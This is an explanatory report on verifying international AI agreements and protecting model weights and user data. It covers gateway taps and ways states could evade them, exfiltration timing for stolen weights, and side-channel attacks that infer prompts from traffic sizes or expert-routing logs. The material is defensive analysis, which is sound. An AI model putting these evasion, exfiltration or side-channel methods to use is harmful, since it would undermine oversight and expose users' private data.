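| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and cyber operations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

A full version of any layer could in principle verify an agreement on its own. But Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the three technical layers until research is much further along. Programmes that rely on staff need less preparation and could start sooner.

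The main advantage of taps over new security features is that inspectors could add them to existing data centres. By Ansari's figures, controls built into chips would not be widespread before the 2030s, whereas Cankaya and colleagues think a first tap device would take months, though only as a demonstration. Baker and colleagues would have expert teams try to defeat any such equipment before mass production.

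The gateway records traffic only at the edge of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it builds on a 2025 proposal for "digital perimeters" around computing clusters, by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Taps between servers would reveal much more about the work, but they would have to handle far more data. Baker and colleagues estimate about 100 gigabytes per second for each tap, more than twice what the gateway would handle for the entire centre. One tap would fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample. Connections between individual chips are even faster and often proprietary. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), no published design hashes the model's internal numbers as they travel through a cluster.

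Without inner taps, a verifier could miss work whose results stay in the building. A state could run an undeclared model overnight to search for flaws in a rival's software, and its staff could read the findings on site. If the declared work kept the data centre's 100,000 accelerators busy only 60% of the time, the operator would have the equivalent of 40,000 to spare. Power meters could reveal that this spare capacity was in use.

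Inspectors would also have to make sure that no cable or radio link bypassed the gateway. A government would therefore have to accept foreign inspectors in its data centre and foreign equipment on every external connection. Because all traffic has to pass through the gateway, a fault could disconnect the centre. The scheme also would not cover servers in undeclared buildings.

### The records the operator has to keep

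The verifier never sees the medical file, but the operator has to keep it. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the operator stores everything that went into the hashes for as long as the agreement requires. If that is a year, the file and its summary stay on the operator's drives for that long, along with every other customer's prompts and answers. Providers already keep some prompts for their own purposes, but the agreement would require them to keep all of them. The scheme protects users' privacy from the foreign verifier, but the stored data makes them more exposed to thieves, curious employees and their own government.

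Baker and colleagues recognise that storage could lead to leaks and conflict with data-protection rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, lets people have their data erased in many situations, but not where EU or national law obliges a company to keep it. A European operator would probably need its government to turn the treaty into such a law, and the client would then lose the right to erasure for as long as the law required the data to be kept.

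Allowing deletion would weaken the verification. Suppose each hash covers packets from 100 customers, and 1% of customers have had their data deleted. About 63% of the hashes (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) would then cover some deleted data, and the operator could no longer reproduce them. The device could instead hash each customer's packets separately and then hash the list of results. That would let the operator delete the medical file, keep its individual hash and still prove the rest. But a dishonest operator would delete what it wanted to hide. If the verifier accepted gaps in 1% of the records, the operator could hide ten times the 0.1% that 3,200 challenges can detect.

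Contracts that promise zero data retention conflict with the scheme even more directly, because they bar the operator from storing the data it would need for a challenge. Confidential computing adds a technical obstacle. If requests remain encrypted inside the data centre, the gateway can hash only the encrypted text. Cankaya and colleagues would have the operator store the encryption keys and the readable text for later challenges, but the operator of a service that hides prompts from it has neither the keys nor the text.

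Baker and colleagues suggest that customers could keep the records themselves and submit them when asked. This suits a bank or a large law firm, and it resembles OpenAI's plan to let business customers store the conversations that its safety software examines. The hashes would reveal any later editing. However, the operator would then need its customers' records to prove its honesty, and some customers will lose their records or refuse to hand them over.

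Small customers could be exempt and just declare that their use complied with the rules. A large violation would then need an implausible number of accomplices, provided somebody checked that the small customers were real. But a small customer might not notice if its answers came from a model that needed less computing than the one the operator had declared, which would free some computing for other purposes.

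Encrypted storage in the customer's own country would reduce the risk of theft and foreign access, but it would not satisfy a contract that forbids any storage.

A shorter storage period would help more. If the operator had to keep records for only seven days, the storage needed would fall from 1,260 petabytes to about 24. The verifier would have to make its challenges within the week, which is quite feasible, since 3,200 challenges a week is fewer than 460 a day.

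The most promising suggestion is to store only a small sample. The verifier would pick hashes blindly as they arrived, and the operator would keep the matching texts and delete everything else. If the verifier announced its picks within an hour, the operator would need to hold at most 144 terabytes at a time, which fits on six large hard drives. With 150 tokens per hash, the centre would generate about 800 billion hashes a week. If the verifier picked 3,200 of them, the chance that any part of a 500-token summary was kept would be at most about one in 500,000, even if its tokens were spread over 500 different hashes.

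Baker and colleagues warn that an operator who learns the verifier's picks as they happen might adjust its work to influence the sample. The gateway should limit this because it hashes each answer before the verifier picks. A zero-retention contract would still need an exception for the hour of storage and the rare answer that is picked, but a bank might accept that more readily than a year of complete records.

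With sampling, the verifier could not investigate past activity. If a whistleblower reported in March that the centre had run a banned model in January, the verifier would still have the hashes, but nearly all the texts would be gone.

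## Controlling the weights instead: export rules, developer security and open models

A deployer needs a copy of the model's weights as well as chips. If only a few companies have the weights, it matters much less who owns the chips. The trillion-weight model in the earlier examples is a 1 TB file, which its developer can encrypt, store only in chosen buildings and refuse to send abroad. A government can also require a licence before the file leaves the country, and the United States had such a rule in its regulations for almost two years.

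### An export control that never took hold

The Biden administration announced the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, added a heading to the export control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which Executive Order 14110 required a report. Exporting these weights to any country would have required authorisation.

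BIS wanted to control weights as well as chips because a model's basic design is often public, or fairly easy to work out, while the weights are much harder to reproduce. It also considered weights easier to divert than chips, since a thief can copy them and immediately send them anywhere in the world.

An American developer that wanted to place copies of its best model in Paris, Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai would have faced different rules in each city. France was one of 18 low-risk destinations outside the United States, so a French cloud company could have received the weights under an exception if its ultimate parent was also headquartered in that group. A Malaysian cloud company would normally have needed a licence, to which BIS could have attached security conditions. Shipments to China would have remained "essentially prohibited", according to Mondaq.

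The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. A bank in Kuala Lumpur could still have sent its questions to a copy of the model in Virginia. BIS would have controlled where the weights were kept without needing to see prompts, so the rule would have had little effect on users' privacy. It would have affected data sovereignty more, because the easiest way for the bank to use the model would have been to send its data to servers in another country.

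According to the National Law Review, the rule would also have covered some weights made outside the United States, those of models produced in foreign data centres with controlled chips. A French developer that trained a large closed model in Paris on H100s might therefore have needed American permission to send its own model to a customer in Malaysia. ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* also lists a new warning sign for cloud companies, a customer headquartered abroad that wanted help training a model covered by 4E091. Without that provision, such a customer could have trained the model on rented American machines and taken the weights home.

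Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The formal rescission took another eighteen months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

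That May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. A developer that sent controlled weights to Malaysia without authorisation in that period would have broken a rule that the government had publicly promised not to enforce.

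The November 2026 rule on remote access finally removed heading 4E091 and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The Vanguard USA reported that the new rule's text said the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

The control on weights was part of a much larger and more unpopular rule about chips. It ended with that rule, and nobody found out whether it would have worked. The rule's first critics did not complain about weights. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes a trade association that feared for global supply chains and an Nvidia executive who objected that the rule covered technology found in gaming computers.

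A licence requirement would have restrained only people who apply for licences. It could have kept an American company from placing its model in a poorly guarded foreign data centre, and its security conditions for copies stored abroad were probably its most useful part. The developer's own security matters more than licensing for preventing theft.

### Why the rule exempted open weights

BIS would not have required a licence for open-weight models, and described this as its general practice. American export rules mostly exempt published material, since there is little point in licensing the export of a file that anyone abroad can download. BIS also cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, that recommended monitoring the risks of open models rather than restricting the models immediately.

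A developer would therefore have needed permission to give its weights to one company in Malaysia, but not to publish them for the whole world. This was probably a small loophole, since few companies would publish their most valuable secret just to avoid applying for permission. But the rule would not have stopped a developer that wanted to publish a dangerous model for other reasons.

Open models also affected how many closed ones the rule covered. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that 4E091 excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If somebody had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that figure would have been exempt. This was sensible, because guarding a model achieves little when a better one is free. But training operations are only a rough measure of what a model can do, so a closed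 model with a more efficient training method could have been exempt despite being more dangerous than a larger open one.

### How developers guard the file

RAND has defined five levels of security for weights. According to the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), a developer at the first level can probably keep out amateurs, and one at the third can probably keep out cybercrime groups and disloyal employees. The fourth level should stop most standard operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, and the fifth should stop most of their top-priority operations.

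When Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that a second person approve access to the weights and early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. It aimed these controls mainly at non-state attackers and did not claim that they would withstand the most sophisticated states. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for its ChatGPT agent lists access restrictions, hardened infrastructure, controls on outgoing data and monitoring. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves and give little detail, partly because detail would help attackers.

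The oldest precaution is to keep few copies of the weights. A model in commercial use necessarily has many copies, so the developer has to ensure instead that they are kept in few places and that few people have access to them. A data centre with 100,000 H200s that serves a trillion-weight model has a full copy in the memory of each of its 12,500 servers. The developer can still avoid leaving other copies on researchers' laptops, in forgotten backups or with partners that no longer need them.

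Encryption protects the copies on disk, but a server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the developer must decide which servers get the key. Attestation, the signed report on a machine's software described under confidential computing, offers a way to decide automatically:

1. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form and puts the key in a separate, heavily guarded key service.
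2. A server that is about to load the model sends its attestation to the key service.
3. The key service checks that the chips are genuine and that the software matches an approved version.
4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key so that only the server's protected area can read it, and sends it.
5. The server decrypts the weights inside the protected area, where an administrator cannot copy them.

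Anthropic's design study with Pattern Labs applies confidential computing to weights as well as prompts. Somebody who steals a backup drive can't use the encrypted weights on it without the key. This protection is most valuable when a developer's model runs in another company's data centre, as OpenAI's models do on Google's cloud. It also lets the developer enforce a kind of licence. If the cloud company broke its contract, the developer could withhold the key the next time a server restarted, making the encrypted copies unusable. A foreign customer would depend on the developer about as much as the owner of a licence-controlled chip depends on the licensing authority.

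Attested key release has the same weakness as the rest of confidential computing. If a state that owns the server breaks into the chip even once, it has a readable copy of the weights and needs no further keys. The method also doesn't help if a flaw in the approved software lets an intruder send the weights out.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An intruder inside the network still has to get the file out, and weights are unusually large for a secret. A stolen password fits in a single message, but 1 TB is 8 trillion bits:

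time to copy = size of the weights in bits ÷ outgoing bandwidth

At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary office connection, copying the file takes 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours, so a thief could finish in one evening after the staff had left. At 1 megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, or 93 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. If the thief first compressed the weights from 8 bits to 4, the time would fall to 46 days, but the model would lose some quality.

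A limit this low is practical because text needs little bandwidth. The eight-chip server from the earlier examples sends out only about 70 kilobits of text per second, so a connection of 1 megabit per second could carry the answers of 14 such servers. A service that produces images or video needs much more bandwidth, so the method gives less protection there.

A limit on outgoing data also gets weaker as a service grows. A data centre that writes 200 million tokens per second sends out 6.4 gigabits of text per second. If its total limit were just high enough for that traffic, an intruder who could use all of it would have the weights in 21 minutes. Limiting each server separately doesn't solve the problem. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls 10,000 servers could take a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. At 1 megabit per second per server, that would take about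 13 minutes. A large developer therefore needs to keep a break-in on one server from spreading to the others and watch for machines that send more than their users' requests can explain.

An intruder who stays within normal traffic could try to hide the weights in the model's answers. A developer can greatly slow such a leak by replaying answers on a trusted server, but cannot stop it completely, according to Rinberg and colleagues and to Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*.

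Slowing a theft may be enough. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if a leak takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. Bandwidth limits don't protect small secrets such as passwords or a client's medical file, which can leak through even a very slow connection. Nor do they stop an employee with physical access, who could copy data onto a 1 TB memory card. The card is smaller than a postage stamp and much easier to carry out than a server with eight H200s, which weighs more than 100 kg.

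### Weights compared with chips

| | Weights | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the model in use | Yes, as long as nobody alters the file | No, unless the model is built into the chip |
| Cost of one more | Almost nothing | Often tens of thousands of dollars |
| Sign of a theft | Perhaps none, because the original is still there | A chip is missing |
| Recovery after a theft | Practically impossible once a readable copy is out | Possible if an inspector finds the chip |
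| Users' data needed for the control | Usually none | None for counting or locating chips, but a lot for judging what they are used for |

A control on weights can apply to one dangerous model and affect only the people who have it, whereas a rule about H200 chips affects a hospital's image analysis as much as a hacker's chatbot. A fingerprint of the weights can also link a safety test to the service that people use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running both the test and the service in trusted execution environments, so that an outside party can confirm that the weights are the same. They doubt, however, that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

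Controlling the weights is also good for users' privacy. To guard them, a developer has to watch its own staff, its keys and the amount of data leaving its buildings. None of this requires reading what users submit, such as a medical file from a law firm's employee. The exception is replaying the model's answers to check for weights hidden in them, because the trusted server needs the users' prompts to do this.

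The main disadvantage of controlling weights instead of chips is that a leak is permanent. If someone steals 400 of a Malaysian neocloud's 10,000 chips, an inventory can reveal the loss, and the thief has only those 400. If someone steals a readable copy of the weights, the neocloud's own copy still works, no inventory shows a gap, and the thief can make a thousand more copies in a day. Chips also wear out, so their owner has to keep buying new ones from a handful of manufacturers. A stolen file keeps working indefinitely, although better models will eventually make it less valuable.

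A stolen copy is also hard to recognise, because changing one weight out of a trillion gives the file a completely different fingerprint but has no noticeable effect on the model's answers. Fingerprints therefore work well for a deployer that wants to prove it is running an approved model, but they are close to useless for finding a thief.

### Why guarded weights make machines easier to watch

The two kinds of control work better together. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but speak for themselves, call it difficult for a treaty partner to monitor every copy of a deployed model, because the inspector has to know everywhere the model runs. One approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and to monitor that data centre closely.

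The numbers alone make their reasoning persuasive. If a model exists only in three data centres, inspectors can put network taps on three buildings and replay a sample of the work. If one copy gets out, any server with enough memory might be running it. A million H200s would fill 125,000 such servers, and an inspector would have to account for all of them to be sure no unmonitored copy was in use. Good security for the weights reduces both the number of machines that need watching and the number of uninvolved users whose traffic passes through a tap.

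Chip controls complement weight security, because a state that cannot steal a model may decide to train its own. Scher and Thiergart think the United States might be able to govern the most advanced models through domestic law, at least for a short time, if strict export controls on chips preserved its lead and very strong security protected the weights. If either failed, other states could run such models outside American control.

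Developers have commercial reasons to store model weights at many sites. Users want fast answers, and many want a data centre in their own country. BIS acknowledged in the Diffusion Rule that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. Each additional site or cloud partner adds administrators, cables and disks that the developer must secure. A ministry that requires a model to be hosted in its own country may have good data sovereignty reasons, but the requirement makes the model a little easier to steal.

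### When the weights are public

None of this protection applies to an open-weight model, because its developer has deliberately released the weights for anyone to download legally. Safety training doesn't reliably survive either, since anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing requests. How much guarding closed models still helps therefore depends on how far open models lag behind them.

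Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. In early 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. The two gaps are related because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Both estimates rely on benchmarks, which may overstate the abilities of open models if their developers tune them for the tests. The estimates also exclude unreleased models that companies use internally.

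On these figures, keeping a closed model secret delays the spread of its abilities by some months. At 1 megabit per second, a thief would need 93 days to copy a terabyte, and on the shorter estimate an open model of similar quality would appear at about the time the copy finished. That delay is still useful. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, hospitals and software companies could use it to repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. They would have to do so quickly, so a hospital that updates its systems once a year would gain very little.

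Anyone who wants to restrict a model's weights must do so before they are published. A developer could offer the model only through its own service for a few months, see how people misuse it and then decide whether to publish the weights. A government could require a safety test before publication. Such a rule would reduce privacy, though this is easy to overlook because the rule involves no monitoring. If developers stopped publishing their best models, a law firm that now runs one on its own machine would have to choose between using a weaker model and sending medical files to a provider. A national rule would also have limited effect, because a developer in another country could publish a similar model.

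Once a model's weights are published, hardware is the only physical control point left. It is a fairly weak one for small deployments, which may need only a single server or even a consumer device. Chip controls also work slowly, because a government alarmed by a newly published model can restrict future chip sales but can do little about the servers people already own.

Cloud companies could react faster by refusing to host a particular model. Their billing records don't show which customers are running it, so they would first have to find out. A list of forbidden fingerprints would not help, because people adapt popular open models in thousands of ways. Cloud companies could instead use attestation to allow only models on an approved list. That would stop most customers from running the forbidden model, but anyone who had adapted a harmless one would again have to wait for approval.

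## What usage records reveal about users: kept prompts and leaks from metadata

Most large deployers already monitor their users, although no export rule or treaty requires it. They store prompts and answers for several weeks so that software, and sometimes employees, can look for abuse. Proposals for government monitoring would usually collect only metadata, such as the size and timing of messages, a chip's power draw or a log of which parts of a model were active. But researchers have used such metadata to infer the topic of a conversation and, in one experiment, to recover most of the text.

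### How long providers keep prompts

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. The logs can contain prompts, answers and the labels that its classifiers attach to them. The company may keep them longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. If the law firm's chatbot runs on a standard API account, a copy of the client's medical file can stay with OpenAI for a month after the employee reads the summary.

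Ansari found the same default when he surveyed providers' documentation in May 2026. For Google's platform he lists a standard period of 90 days, and 60 days under a special addendum for designated models, among them Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. OpenAI's default has not changed since then, but its terms now contain more arrangements than the two alternatives in Ansari's survey (Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention):

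| Arrangement | What OpenAI keeps | Who may read it there |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts and answers, normally for up to 30 days | Software, and possibly staff |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | No content in the abuse logs, but some features still store conversations | Nobody reads content for abuse monitoring |
| Zero Data Retention | Almost no content | Nobody |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | The same, while the customer stores the conversations | Software checks the customer's copy |
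| Private Retention | Content in encrypted logs on servers that OpenAI manages | Software, and staff only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | Software and staff |

Customers need OpenAI's approval to opt out of default data retention. The Next Web describes zero retention as an option for eligible API customers, so an employee who pastes the file into her personal ChatGPT account cannot choose it. For personal chats, OpenAI promises in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* to add features that will hide data even from its own employees. The exceptions are the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life or a massive cyberattack, which software may pass to human reviewers.

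"Zero" is also slightly inaccurate. To avoid processing the same prompt twice, OpenAI may keep an encrypted key-value cache on the server's local storage for up to 24 hours, and this cache can include data derived from the medical file.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model with written notice. It may move the customer to Safety Retention only where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, but its terms set no such condition for a move to Private Retention.

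### Stricter rules for the strongest models

Anthropic went further and made retention the rule for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company designated in June 2026, and versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both, the latest of which it added on 9 November. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days, which is normally the maximum at OpenAI, and then deletes them automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

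The rule also applies when a customer uses these models through another company's cloud. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude Fable 5 as unavailable to accounts on the default setting and allowed its use only under a setting that shares data with the model's provider.

Anthropic's reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, like the two harmless-looking questions about a hospital's software in the earlier example. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the case of a thief who uses a stolen password, for example to sign in to the chatbot as the law firm's employee. Each request comes from a valid account, and a filter that keeps no records cannot compare it with earlier ones. Software with a month of records could detect that an account once used to summarise contracts is now being used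 to write attack code at three in the morning.

This is a good argument for keeping some records, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic has to hold them. Customers in regulated industries objected, and Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company relaxed the requirement in September. The change is narrower than that headline suggests. Eligible customers may use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications until Anthropic's replacement system is ready. The 30-day minimum still applies to everyone else.

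### Topics from encrypted traffic

Keeping only metadata seems like a reasonable compromise. The best-known test of how much metadata reveals assumes an observer with far less access than a deployer has, such as an internet provider carrying an employee's encrypted traffic.

Encryption hides the words but not their length:

size of encrypted message = size of text + constant

If the constant were 100 bytes and the chatbot sent one token at a time, the word "stable" would take up 106 bytes and "unchanged" 109. The internet provider sees a long series of these sizes, with a short pause between messages.

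McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this series reveals the topic. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted answers. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and pauses, holding back a fifth of the phrasings for the test.

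McDonald and Bar Or's score combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of target conversations that the classifier finds. Perfect detection scores 100% and guessing scores about 50%. They put 17 of the 28 models above 98%, but in their table only 13 reach that figure and 17 exceed 97%. Google's Gemini models scored 82–84%, and Amazon's Nova Lite was the least exposed at 71%. Size mattered much more than timing for most of the worst-affected models. For Mistral Large, one type of classifier scored 100% using sizes alone and 64% using pauses alone.

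Almost half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, a far higher share than in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a case with one target conversation among 10,000 others. They calculated that for 17 models, every alarm would be correct even if the classifier found a fifth of the target conversations.

That projection needs a good deal of caution. The published figures imply that each test included only about 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among 2,343 corresponds to 4.27 per 10,000. If the classifier finds half of the target conversations, its precision is then

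0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5%

which is exactly what the table shows for four of the models. A single mistake was therefore enough to reduce precision from 100% to 10.5%. A classifier that makes no mistakes in 2,343 attempts could still have a true error rate of about 1 in 800, by the usual 95% standard. Among 10,000 ordinary conversations it would then raise about 13 false alarms. If it found a fifth of the target conversations, that would be 64 false alarms for every correct one.

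Microsoft's own account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), acknowledges that the amount and variety of the data limit these estimates, but still calls the threat practical. The experiment doesn't establish that a government could pick out one conversation in 10,000 across a whole country. The threat is more worrying for a journalist or lawyer whom the government already suspects, because an observer could combine evidence from many of that person's conversations. The method's performance also kept improving when McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations with one model. But they tested one topic and single short questions, so their results don't show how well the method would work on a summary of a long medical file.

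### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or warned providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to introduce fixes, and several never answered.

OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each message, so that its size no longer matches the token's. In a test on GPT-4o-mini in Microsoft's cloud, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical, though the drop looks small. That judgement is plausible for mass surveillance, where even a few extra false alarms per thousand conversations would far outnumber the correct ones.

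Sending several tokens together also helps. In a simulation, groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models, though the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Users wait only slightly longer, since five tokens take 0.15 seconds at 34 tokens per second, the speed of the H200 server in the earlier examples. A third method, inserting fake messages between the real ones, reduced the score by a similar amount but doubled or tripled the traffic.

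Timing can reveal more when a service uses speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses, because predictable text then arrives in longer bursts. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the summary of a study in which an observer tried to recognise which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. Depending on the type of speculative decoding, the observer was right 78–100% of the time at a low temperature (the setting for randomness) and 24–99.6% of the time at a higher one. Recognising one of 50 known prompts is much easier than reading an unknown one, but an employer or a government may well have a list of prompts it wants to find.

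Even the token counts used for billing can reveal something about a user's requests. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research that used the number of output tokens to help identify the language of a translation. Ansari notes that all four large providers he surveyed already count the tokens of every request. An exact count is also weak evidence of which document a user submitted. If a hospital knows that its file has 10,437 tokens, and a law firm's usage record contains a prompt of just over that length on the right day, the hospital has some reason to think that the firm submitted the file.

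### Expert-routing records

More detailed metadata comes from inside the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router chooses which parts, called experts, process each token at every layer. Ansari discusses logging these choices so that a regulator could see whether a deployment is used mostly for writing code, recalling facts or long reasoning. He rates the idea as feasible within two or three years because the software already generates the information, but none of the providers he surveyed offers it to customers.

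*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) shows how revealing a log of a model's expert choices could be. The paper used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with 24 layers, each of which chooses four of its 32 experts for every token. There are 35,960 ways to choose four from 32, so one layer's choice can carry at most log₂ 35,960 = 15.1 bits, and 24 layers at most 363. The choices are far from random, and the information measured in each layer adds up to only 206 bits. Identifying one of the 201,088 tokens in the model's vocabulary takes at most 17.6 bits. The log could therefore hold more than enough information to identify each token, though much of what it holds repeats from layer to layer or concerns the context.

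Nuriyev and Kulp ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text, in passages of 32 tokens, and recorded which experts it used for each token. They trained a second model to recover the text from those records, then tested it on 10 million tokens that were not in its training data. A simple version that processed each token separately recovered 63.1% of them. A version that used the whole passage recovered 91.2%, or about 29 tokens out of 32, and a reader could easily guess most of the rest.

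These conditions favour the attacker, who had records from all 24 layers and could train on the same model. Anyone can train on an open-weight model, but for a closed one the attacker would need examples from inside the company. Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure recovery from only some of the layers or transfer to a different model, and they have no systematic results for passages of hundreds or thousands of tokens. When they replaced some of the recorded experts with random ones, recovery got worse but did not stop. They conclude that a company should protect these records as carefully as the text itself.

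A regulator that received such a log would need little more than a copy of the model to read much of what users wrote. If the law firm's provider deleted prompts as promised but kept the routing records, the deletion would do almost nothing to keep those prompts private.

An attacker may not need the log. *MoEcho* (2025) describes how a program without administrator rights, running on the same Nvidia A6000 chip, could use the performance counters to find how much work each expert received. A second method exploited a shared cache of memory addresses to find the order in which the experts ran, with an error rate of 3.4%. Ansari's proposals for metering hardware rely on similar counters, so access to those counters matters for privacy as well as accuracy.

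### Power readings

The evidence on power is more limited and mostly concerns the operator's secrets. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, used a GPU's power and temperature readings to infer details of a model's architecture, such as its layers and attention heads, the units that relate tokens to one another. They needed only an ordinary user's access. They then used these details to build inputs that misled the model more than 93% of the time on average.

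Attacks that measure power draw have recovered the design of models, which is far from recovering a user's prompt. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest that an attacker could use power draw or electromagnetic emissions to find out which of a model's experts are active, then reconstruct the text from that, but they tested only the reconstruction. The threat to users from power measurements is plausible but unproven so far.

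How much power readings reveal about users depends largely on how often they are taken. The H200 server in the earlier examples needs about 29 milliseconds to write one token in each of 64 conversations. An average over one minute therefore mixes about 2,000 steps and 130,000 tokens, and nobody could find the medical file in it. This would not hold for a sensor that took thousands of readings per second on a server with a single user. A regulator checking whether a hall draws more power than its declared chips should need has no use for such a sensor, and a rule could forbid it.

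### What less detail costs

Aggregation means reporting totals or patterns for many users instead of individual records. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, aggregates conversations. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups. Clio hides small groups because a description of five people's conversations might identify one of them.

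The minimum group size determines how much privacy users have and how much misuse analysts miss. If analysts saw only groups with at least 1,000 users, a legal client with a rare disease would be fairly safe, but analysts would also miss a gang with 20 accounts that was preparing attacks on hospitals. Lowering the minimum to ten would reveal the gang and perhaps the client. Aggregation is best at finding widespread misuse, such as thousands of accounts writing the same spam. It protects users only from the people who read the report, because the deployer's software has to process the original conversations first.

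Aggregation would help even more with routing records. If gpt-oss-20b ran on a server that produced 2,200 tokens per second, it would handle about 190 million tokens a day. Keeping only a daily total for each of the 32 experts in each of the 24 layers would reduce the day's records to 768 numbers. Those totals might still show that a service had moved from conversation to programming, but no one could reconstruct a sentence from them. The regulator would also miss a hacker's exchange of 1,500 tokens, because it would make up less than a thousandth of one percent of the day's total.

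Coarser records work in much the same way for a single customer. Rounding the count of 10,437 tokens to the nearest thousand would leave the hospital with many possible matches and hardly affect a bill or a compute threshold. But it would also hide a few hundred undeclared tokens that an operator slipped into each request. Delay is useful mainly against live surveillance. If usage records arrive a month late, a government cannot use them to find out who is asking about a protest tonight. The same delay would prevent a regulator from using them to stop a two-day attack.

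Separate custody leaves the records complete but changes who holds them. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for example, the customer keeps the records and also receives any warnings. Anthropic says more than 100 customers helped develop the system, including large banks whose rules restrict who may see certain information.

The arrangement works well against stolen passwords but poorly against a dishonest customer, and it may make accounts harder to link. Anthropic argued for retention partly because attackers spread their work over several accounts, but it hasn't explained how its software would link different customers' accounts if each customer keeps its own records.

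Deletion limits the damage when every other protection fails:

requests exposed in a break-in = requests per day × days kept

If the law firm submits 1,000 documents a day, an intruder in the provider's logs would find 7,000 of them if the provider keeps logs for a week, 30,000 if it keeps them for 30 days, and 90,000 if it keeps them for 90 days. Shorter retention also limits which patterns the provider can detect. If an attacker waits ten days between two suspicious requests, a 30-day log would contain both requests but a seven-day log would not. If the attacker waits five weeks, neither log would contain both.

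Keeping only what a classifier flags, as OpenAI does under Safety Retention, exposes far fewer ordinary users than keeping everything. But the classifier can miss the two questions about the hospital's software, since each looks harmless by itself.

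## Data centres under foreign control: who can read the data and who can cut the service

If a provider keeps prompts for 30 days, a court can demand all the prompts from that period. Which country's courts can do so depends on more than where the servers are. Suppose a law firm in Lyon uses a chatbot that runs on an American company's cloud in Frankfurt. A medical file the firm uploads never leaves the European Union, so the company can truthfully promise data residency. But the company has to obey American courts, and the accelerators, their firmware and perhaps the model also come from American companies.

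Discussions of data sovereignty often run together three questions: where the machines are, whose law binds the company that runs them, and who controls the chips, updates and encryption keys. For the Lyon firm, the answers can point to different countries:

| Where the firm sends the file | Location | Law that binds the operator | Control of chips, updates and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud in Frankfurt | Germany | German, EU and American | American companies, unless the customer holds the keys |
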